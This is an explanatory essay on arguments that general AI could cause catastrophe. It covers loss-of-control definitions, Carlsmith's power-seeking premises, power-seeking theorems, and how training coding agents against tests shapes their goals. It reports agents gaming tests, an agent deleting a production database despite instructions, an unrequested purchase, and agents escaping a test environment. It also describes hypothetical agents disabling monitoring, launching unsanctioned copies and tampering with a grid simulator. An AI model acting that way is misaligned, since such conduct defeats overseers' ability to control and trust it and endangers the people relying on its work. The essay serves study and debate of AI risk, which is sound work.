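# Arguments that general AI could cause catastrophe, and whether its use as a software engineer bears on them

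## What is being claimed, and what would it mean for coding work to matter?

Some researchers argue that general AI systems could escape human control or cause very large-scale harm in some other way, up to and including human extinction. A general AI system is a single system that can do many kinds of intellectual work, such as drafting contracts, answering medical questions and writing programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls such systems "general-purpose AI". In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, contrasts them with task-specific AI, which does one well-defined job in one domain.

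General AI systems now work as software developers, often for hours with little supervision, and the companies that build them use them for their own programming. It is not obvious that this work has anything to do with catastrophe, since most programming is mundane and repairing a payment form seems far removed from threatening anyone's life.

The Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked AI developers at a summit in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The argument behind his question is that developers build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, that some of those systems pursue something their makers did not intend, and that the makers notice too late or cannot stop them. Many versions of the argument add instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very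 different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, summarizes the argument as three conditions in the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it".

Some routes to catastrophe don't require an AI to have unwanted goals. In July, Bengio named malicious users, as well as AI acting on its own, as possible sources of catastrophic harm (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*).

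Nobody has measured the probability of any of this. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. This is his personal judgement, posted in reply to a colleague's resignation thread. The UN panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI system actively evading control will become a significant risk.

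### Misalignment and catastrophe

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes it from ordinary error. A system may answer wrongly because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and more competence usually helps. But when a capable system's actions work together toward a goal that conflicts with the user's, more competence can make things worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

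Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to make a failing test pass. A weak system might write a faulty repair, while another might rewrite the test so that it passes whatever the program does. Researchers call the second behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Programmers can train the first system to write better repairs, but extra skill would only help the second hide its edit. Alignment researchers try to prevent such behaviour at its source, whereas others, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes, concentrate on external control and security.

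In its loosest common use, "catastrophic" means harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, and the threshold can be almost anywhere in that range. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a low one, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, as the California Assembly analysis of the bill explains, and the model must have behaved in one of several listed ways. These include, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evading the developer's or user's control.

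Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, some 160 million times the statute's figure. If an AI system, unaided, carried out a cyberattack that shut down a large hospital group's computers for a week, the attack could plausibly meet the Californian test but would leave civilisation intact. Evidence of catastrophic risk in the statute's sense therefore shows very little about whether humanity will survive, and doubting the argument for extinction is not in itself a reason to doubt the argument for this lesser risk.

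### How much control, lost for how long?

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote their "Loss of Control Playbook" partly because the phrase had come to cover everything from a shopping assistant that disobeys its user to human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions from governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate how much harm would result.

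They sorted outcomes into three degrees by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

A deviation does limited harm and people can contain it easily. One of the paper's examples is Replit's coding system, which wiped a production database (the live store of data on which a service depends) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Another is OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

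Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt, and people eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios fall into this category.

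Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The other four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The border between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and they adjusted that sum for inflation. It happens to fall close to SB 53's property threshold. To plot the scenarios they used a logarithmic score:

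score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An outcome that costs $550 trillion scores 100, and one at the $1.4 billion border for loss of control scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Because no concrete scenario in the literature fell below the border, deviations below it are not classed as loss of control.

The numbers are less reliable than the categories. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a huge disaster that ends in a day from a smaller, irreversible one. They acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect proxy and that the boundaries are inexact. They add that some small deviations could be early signs of larger failures, and that an event can cascade from one degree to the next.

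Official bodies define loss of control differently. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, limits the term to AI systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition as using the term for a permanent, irrecoverable loss of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path back. The UN panel's first report, in July, warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The definition in the panel's September brief is much less demanding. It requires only that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", not that this condition last.

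Much of the public dispute about whether humans have already lost control depends on this difference. Russell says that significant loss-of-control events are happening now, citing the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI does not seem to have happened. Russell has a strong case under the UN panel's definition, as does Thickstun under the Safety Report's. The broad definition is more convenient because it lets one term cover a range of events, but it is safe to use only if one also says how bad the loss was and whether people recovered from it.

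### What a coding agent does

The UN panel describes an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with whatever tools it has. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human direction. Thickstun told Anadolu that agents are different because they carry on working while the user has a shower or goes to sleep.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. An engineer describes the fault in a sentence or two and starts an agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools to search files, edit them and run commands. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The agent does all its work by repeating this loop. It searches for the payment code, reads the relevant files and drafts a plan. It then writes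 a test that reproduces the double charge, changes the code and runs the test. If the test fails, the agent uses the error message to make another change, and it may need dozens of attempts. Once the test passes, it submits the change with a short description. A colleague, or sometimes another AI system, reviews the change, and somebody merges it into the main body of code, from which it eventually reaches customers.

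How much could go wrong depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read files and suggest edits can do little by itself. If it can run commands, it can install software, delete data or contact other machines, unless something blocks it. If it also has access to the live service, a mistaken command can cause an outage.

The most sensitive case is internal deployment, an AI company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, for its own work. There an agent may have write access to the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially to the pipelines that train and evaluate AI models. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the usual safeguards from public documents. A person ordinarily reviews the agent's code before it enters the main codebase. Commands outside an approved list usually need human permission. At least some agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment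 that limits what they can reach. Software logs and flags suspicious activity, and human auditors look closely at a minority of cases. Carlucci and colleagues stress that any given company may not have all of these safeguards. They also question whether some are fast enough, since one publicly documented monitoring delay is 30 minutes, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

The length of the jobs that agents can finish has grown quickly. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320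 minutes; a correction in March then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The UN panel's July report cites a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks.

At that rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon is about 1.3 doublings, or five to nine months, away from a 40-hour horizon, or one working week. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the trend would reach a week-long horizon between August 2026 and around the end of the year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to confirm this.

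Even a sound figure is easy to misread. A 50% horizon of sixteen hours means that the model fails half the tasks that take a person sixteen hours, though the model itself may need far less time. That failure rate would be poor for an employee, but it might not weaken an argument about danger, since an agent that can try repeatedly without anybody noticing may need to succeed only once. The tasks are also mostly programming tasks, so a long horizon is weak evidence about the ability to run a factory or persuade a government.

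### Three ways for a deployment to matter

A capability is something a system can do under favourable conditions. A deployment is one use of the system, in one place, with particular tools and permissions. The stakes can differ between deployments of the same technology. According to the UN panel's July report, chatbots that save doctors time on paperwork are also used for medical advice, where a factual error can injure someone. Stix and colleagues make a similar point with an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and another that helps the army choose targets.

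The arguments for catastrophe mostly concern what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do when it has the chance (its propensities). Coding work is a deployment of such a system, and it can bear on those arguments in three ways.

Coding work can be evidence for or against a premise. When an agent rewrites a test to make it pass, the damage is trivial and quickly undone, but the episode supports the premise that training can produce systems that pursue a good score instead of the task. A long record of agents that had wide permissions and never abused them would be evidence against that premise, but it would be weakened by the UN panel's report that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that recent experiments on matters such as resistance to shutdown are evidence about component capabilities, but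 do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for continued monitoring of the components.

AI coding work can itself raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If coding agents do much of the engineering behind the next AI model, that model may arrive sooner, leaving people less time to make it safe. This is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. If each generation builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. All of this can raise the risk even if no agent misbehaves. Coding agents could also lower the risk by quickly writing monitoring tools and repairing security holes. Stix and colleagues point to another causal route, in which economic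 pressure leads companies to give AI systems wider permissions in higher-stakes settings.

Coding work can also be where harm starts. An agent with write access to an AI company's servers might switch off part of the monitoring and launch copies of itself. That would be a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Carlucci and colleagues argue that people can also lose meaningful control over a codebase gradually, as agents take on more of the writing and checking, with no single dramatic failure for anyone to notice.

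Imagining that every company withdrew its coding agents tomorrow helps separate three ways their work could matter. What people had already learned about training from the agents would still be true. The agents would stop speeding up AI development, but the models they had helped build would still exist. Harm could no longer begin with an agent inside a company's code, but it might begin with a general AI system at a bank or in an army.

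A single event can fall under more than one heading, which makes it easy to count twice. The Replit deletion was a small harm that began in coding work, and it is also evidence that agents do not reliably follow explicit instructions. Its value as evidence does not increase the harm, which was far below $1.4 billion, and the evidence would be just as strong if the company had restored every record within the hour.

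## Why might a capable AI system seek power that nobody gave it?

The usual answer is that an AI system with almost any goal could achieve more of it with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off, so a system that plans well might seek those things even though no one asked it to. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed this idea into a six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

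### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems use a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes they favour. Strategically aware systems can use their model to work out what would happen if they had more computing power, or if they tried to stop people from turning them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the game.

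The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
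4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

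These are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he calls them highly unstable. He notes that people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final number. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity when there was little money in it. Both points suggest that 5% was too low. The estimate might also be too high, since he admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong.

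The third premise is narrower than the claim that AI systems will misbehave. Carlsmith imagines a system that is meant to supply electricity to two towns, but a fault in its goals makes it supply only one during certain storms. The other town could suffer badly, but the operators can switch the system off because it doesn't try to keep its position. If it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted removal, it would be working against them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

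### Why very different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives part of the reason to expect a system with a faulty goal to become an opponent. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent system to work out what is good and then want it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win or to reduce poverty.

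The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice because of how people build these systems. The thesis removes a reason for comfort but gives no reason to expect bad goals.

Instrumental convergence supplies the rest. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, and Carlsmith lists five shared subgoals from their work:

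- staying in existence
- keeping one's goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot told to fetch coffee. If the robot can predict that being switched off would leave the coffee unfetched, it has a reason to avoid that, even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

Simple systems have already learned something like the last item. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. It gave no reward for touching objects, but the hiders learned to lock the blocks in place as barricades. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get over the barricades, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. This clearly shows that a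 system can learn a subgoal nobody specified. It is much weaker evidence about planning, since Carlsmith himself is unsure how much planning the players did. The researchers also had no wish to discourage the players from grabbing things.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would adopt the subgoal of keeping its goals unchanged. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its ends. J. Dmitri Gallow reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, arguing that rationality favours keeping one's desires even if they were picked at random.

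Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. Training might produce a system that plans skilfully towards a bad goal but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He thinks this would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking something that it understands and that would help it. His thesis, as worded, also falls short of his third premise. It implies that a misaligned planner would seek power in some physically possible situation, but the premise requires it to do so in situations it will actually meet. For example, an agent that would seize an unguarded data centre may never come across one.

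### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Sceptics have long suspected that the idea that AI would seek power comes from projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test this suspicion mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. It has a finite number of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The model assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest possible total discounted reward, and it includes nothing that represents emotion or instinct.

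Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one final state, or carry on and then settle in any one of three others. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In six of them, shutdown gets the 4, so the agent does best to shut down. In the other 18, one of the other three states gets the 4, so the agent does best to carry on. Staying switched on is therefore the best choice under three-quarters of these reward functions, and only because it leads to more final states.

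Turner and colleagues generalise this. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s, leaves only the rewards that come afterward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

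In the paper's example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent shuts down, it keeps getting that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it can choose the better of two states and stay there, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent cannot stay in the upper one. If the upper state is better, the agent can be there only every other step, so the room's power, meaning the average reward the agent can get there, lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

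The theorems extend this ordering well beyond evenly spread rewards. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled. Then, whatever one believes about the agent's rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. One condition is that the agent can reach each set of states only through the corresponding action. In many models, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

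Real AI systems don't follow optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending their results to trained systems for later work. Turner and Tadepalli did part of that work in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers a much wider class of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The mathematics does answer the objection that the argument anthropomorphizes AI, because an agent with no human traits can have reason to avoid being switched off.

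### From useful to catastrophic

This may give Carlsmith's argument only limited support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which a catastrophe would require, is that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

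Carlsmith had already considered the objection that most people are not very power-hungry. He thinks their circumstances explain much of this. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint also partly reflects their rough equality with their neighbours, and a much more capable AI system might not be in that position. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover Thorstad's bank robbery example, in which he stipulates that he would get away with the crime and his other values stop him.

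One of Thorstad's three criticisms of the theorems is that they concern the wrong premise. If an AI system already has a goal that would require disempowering people, a tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would have such a goal. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

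Another criticism replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the small tree above had nine Dreamland states and three others, the highest reward would be in Dreamland three times out of four. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there, which would give designers an easy remedy for power-seeking. A sensible agent might instead see entering Dreamland as equivalent to being shut down. But in that case the number of states on each branch was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour, even when most of the states were on the branch where it stayed on.

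The last criticism seems the most damaging. The theorems count how many ways of shuffling an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he places on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, many more of the possible shuffles would make him a criminal. This doesn't make it likely that he could have become one, because his upbringing did not set his values at random, and training does not set an AI system's values at random either.

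Gallow accepts more of the thesis than Thorstad does, but his conclusions still fall far short of predicting catastrophe. He finds that even rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options. But disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. Wanting to keep an option is also weaker than wanting to make it as secure as possible, so an agent might prefer to stay switched on without thinking it worthwhile to take over the power station.

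The most useful reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

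Tarsney proves that the random agent is more likely to choose a branch that offers everything another branch offers and something more. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives could usually get the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

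Most real choices are not like this, because taking one option means giving up another. In these cases, Tarsney's second result limits the first. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Branch A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Branch B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, for whom one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1, expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

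He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, nothing is better than this, and coming very close to it is nearly as good. The prediction is therefore strongest for a system with a real chance of near-total control, and weak for a system among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it wants.

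Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If everyone at a table wants the same pizza and would give way to anyone who asked for a different one, each of them has absolute power over the order. Together, these papers give fairly good support to the general thesis that power is useful for most goals, but the thesis is a rather poor basis for forecasts. Whether a particular AI system would harm people to get power depends on what else it values and on how likely it is to succeed.

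### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a sufficiently capable system would almost certainly seek power that nobody gave it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, a system better than humans at essentially every mental task, everyone on Earth will die.

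In their account, developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards behaviour, and the system acquires whatever goals produce that behaviour, which are probably strange ones that nobody chose. Very few strange goals are best served by keeping people alive, since people use energy and materials and might build a rival system. A superintelligence would win any conflict with people, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

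Carlsmith's estimate is much lower. Multiplying his last four probabilities gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are both feasible and attractive to build, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance close to 100% for the systems they have in mind. Part of the gap exists because the systems differ. Carlsmith deliberately set his threshold low enough to include some that might not be very threatening, whereas a superintelligence has, almost by definition, a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney's result is most predictive when an agent has that chance.

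The objection about other values still applies. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. If an AI system had plenty of other ways to get what it wants, even modest concern for humans could outweigh what it would gain by causing their extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods have almost no chance of producing the right sort of concern. Thorstad is much more hopeful. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

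That exchange is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to kill anyone by crudely misreading its instructions. But it is poor evidence about motives, because a system can describe the right action and then do something else when it has tools and a task to finish. The disagreement is about how training affects a system's goals, which theorems about randomly chosen goals cannot resolve.

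### Where coding agents come in

Coding agents are evidence about the first two of Carlsmith's six premises, which concern whether people can build capable planners and whether anyone will want them. None of the six is about programming, and a system that never wrote code could satisfy them all through persuasion and political strategy.

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems were some mixture of non-planning and strategically unaware. He warned against inferring planning from the ability to program. One might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether models like GPT-3, which produced code as a continuation of text, did any such planning. Present-day coding agents provide much more evidence of planning, since they draft plans and revise them when something fails. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts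 what it does, whatever algorithm it uses. By that standard, coding agents plan, at least within a codebase.

It is less clear how well coding agents would plan outside programming. Carlsmith expects planning to matter most in new and complicated environments with little room for trial and error. Programming is close to the opposite, because failed attempts have almost no consequences for an agent. It may finish a sixteen-hour task through a long series of small corrections, with little foresight. An agent trying to gain power over people who are on their guard would get far fewer second attempts. METR's time horizons can't show whether an agent finished a task by foresight or repeated correction.

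The evidence on strategic awareness is also mixed. Unlike AlphaGo, the language model inside a coding agent has learned from a very wide range of human writing, and it can explain what a server is, who controls it and what happens when someone turns it off. Carlsmith foresaw that such knowledge would be hard to keep out of systems trained on large amounts of internet text. But a system is strategically aware only if it uses this knowledge to make its own plans, and it has little occasion to do that when repairing a payment form.

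The evidence on incentives is stronger. Carlsmith's main reason to doubt the second premise was that businesses might get by with collections of narrow tools, none of which pursued a goal over many steps. Software companies had that choice, and many of them, including the companies that build the models, now pay for general agents that do pursue goals over many steps. Their customers want working software and have no interest in strategic awareness, but Carlsmith counts an incentive to build something even when people want it only as part of a package. If the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he says, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Similarly, if the cheapest way to get a good programmer is to train a model that also understands human institutions, the demand for programmers creates an incentive to build models with that understanding.

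This still doesn't meet the second premise, which requires systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power. It also doesn't bear on the other four, which depend on goals, control and what people do when something goes wrong. An agent's skill at programming is no evidence about whether its goals are good. Even if the first two premises were certain, Carlsmith's 2021 overall estimate would only rise from about 5% to about 10%.

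A coding agent's good behaviour is weaker evidence than one might hope of how a far more capable system would behave, for the reason Tarsney gives. An agent that can edit only one company's files, supervised by reviewers who can revoke its access, has no prospect of near-absolute power and a fair chance of losing its access if it oversteps. Many possible goals would lead it to stay within its permissions, but might lead a more capable system with a much better chance of success to exceed them.

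## Does training on programming tasks produce unwanted goals?

If a coding agent acquired goals that its developers did not intend, those goals would probably come from its training. Developers reward the agent for passing tests and hope that it learns to write good software.

Three claims about the effects of this training are easily confused. There is good evidence for the most modest, that models learn to game tests. The evidence is mixed for a stronger claim, that a model which has learned to cheat at programming also behaves badly elsewhere. There is little direct evidence for the strongest, that training can leave a model with lasting goals, which it would pursue even when nobody was grading it.

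### Training against tests

A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Developers then train it as a coding agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it towards whatever was rewarded. In programming, the reward often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results.

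Outsiders don't know the details of how the big companies train models on programming tasks, but *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the researchers' own set-up. The model receives a competition programming problem, reasons in a marked section of its output, and writes a solution in a sandbox. It scores 1 if the reasoning is in the right format and the solution passes the tests, and 0 otherwise, with a smaller separate reward for the format alone.

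The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model to make the text of the two successes more likely and that of the six failures less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

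Passing the tests is only a proxy for working software. An engineer who wants a shop's software never to charge anyone twice can test a few dozen orders, but not every order that customers will place, and the tests probably won't check whether a colleague could understand the code. Suppose one of the two successful attempts solved the problem, while the other tampered with the test procedure so that it reported a pass. Both score 0.75 above average, so the training program reinforces them equally.

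This is reward hacking, which Anthropic calls specification gaming, and it is older than coding agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that human raters were training to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like a successful grab.

Golechha and colleagues tested how readily language models learn such tricks. They trained four openly available models in an environment with three deliberate loopholes, using problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of them. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs.

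In another version, the prompt did not mention loopholes, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did. A loophole therefore does not always lead to cheating, since a model has to happen to exploit it during training before the reward can reinforce it.

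These experiments can't show how common loopholes are in commercial training, because the researchers added the loopholes deliberately. But the companies do report the problem. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The claim that models learn to game tests is among the best supported in this field.

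### The electricity grid

A model that cheats at a programming competition harms nobody. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the same behaviour would be catastrophic. Its example is an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid.

The utility rewards the agent for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds. The simulation should reveal this danger, so the agent also changes the simulator, and the code still passes. The utility sees fewer outages and perfect test results while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

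An incompetent agent could not do this. If it did nothing, the grid would run as before, and if it made random changes, it would struggle to produce even one that a reviewer would accept. The danger comes from an agent that understands the grid well enough to find the easiest way to a high score, even if it doesn't want power or dislike people.

The utility could easily fix this reward once somebody noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually rule out any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They try to prove this for what they call consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them.

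Their definition of catastrophe concerns value, not casualties, and it uses two baselines. An agent that acts without any information about the world or its designer's wishes achieves very little, good or bad, so things stay roughly as they were. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges things to suit that objective, with much worse results on average. The safety threshold, V†, lies somewhere between these two levels, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. The main theorem says that if a highly capable agent stays above the threshold, then

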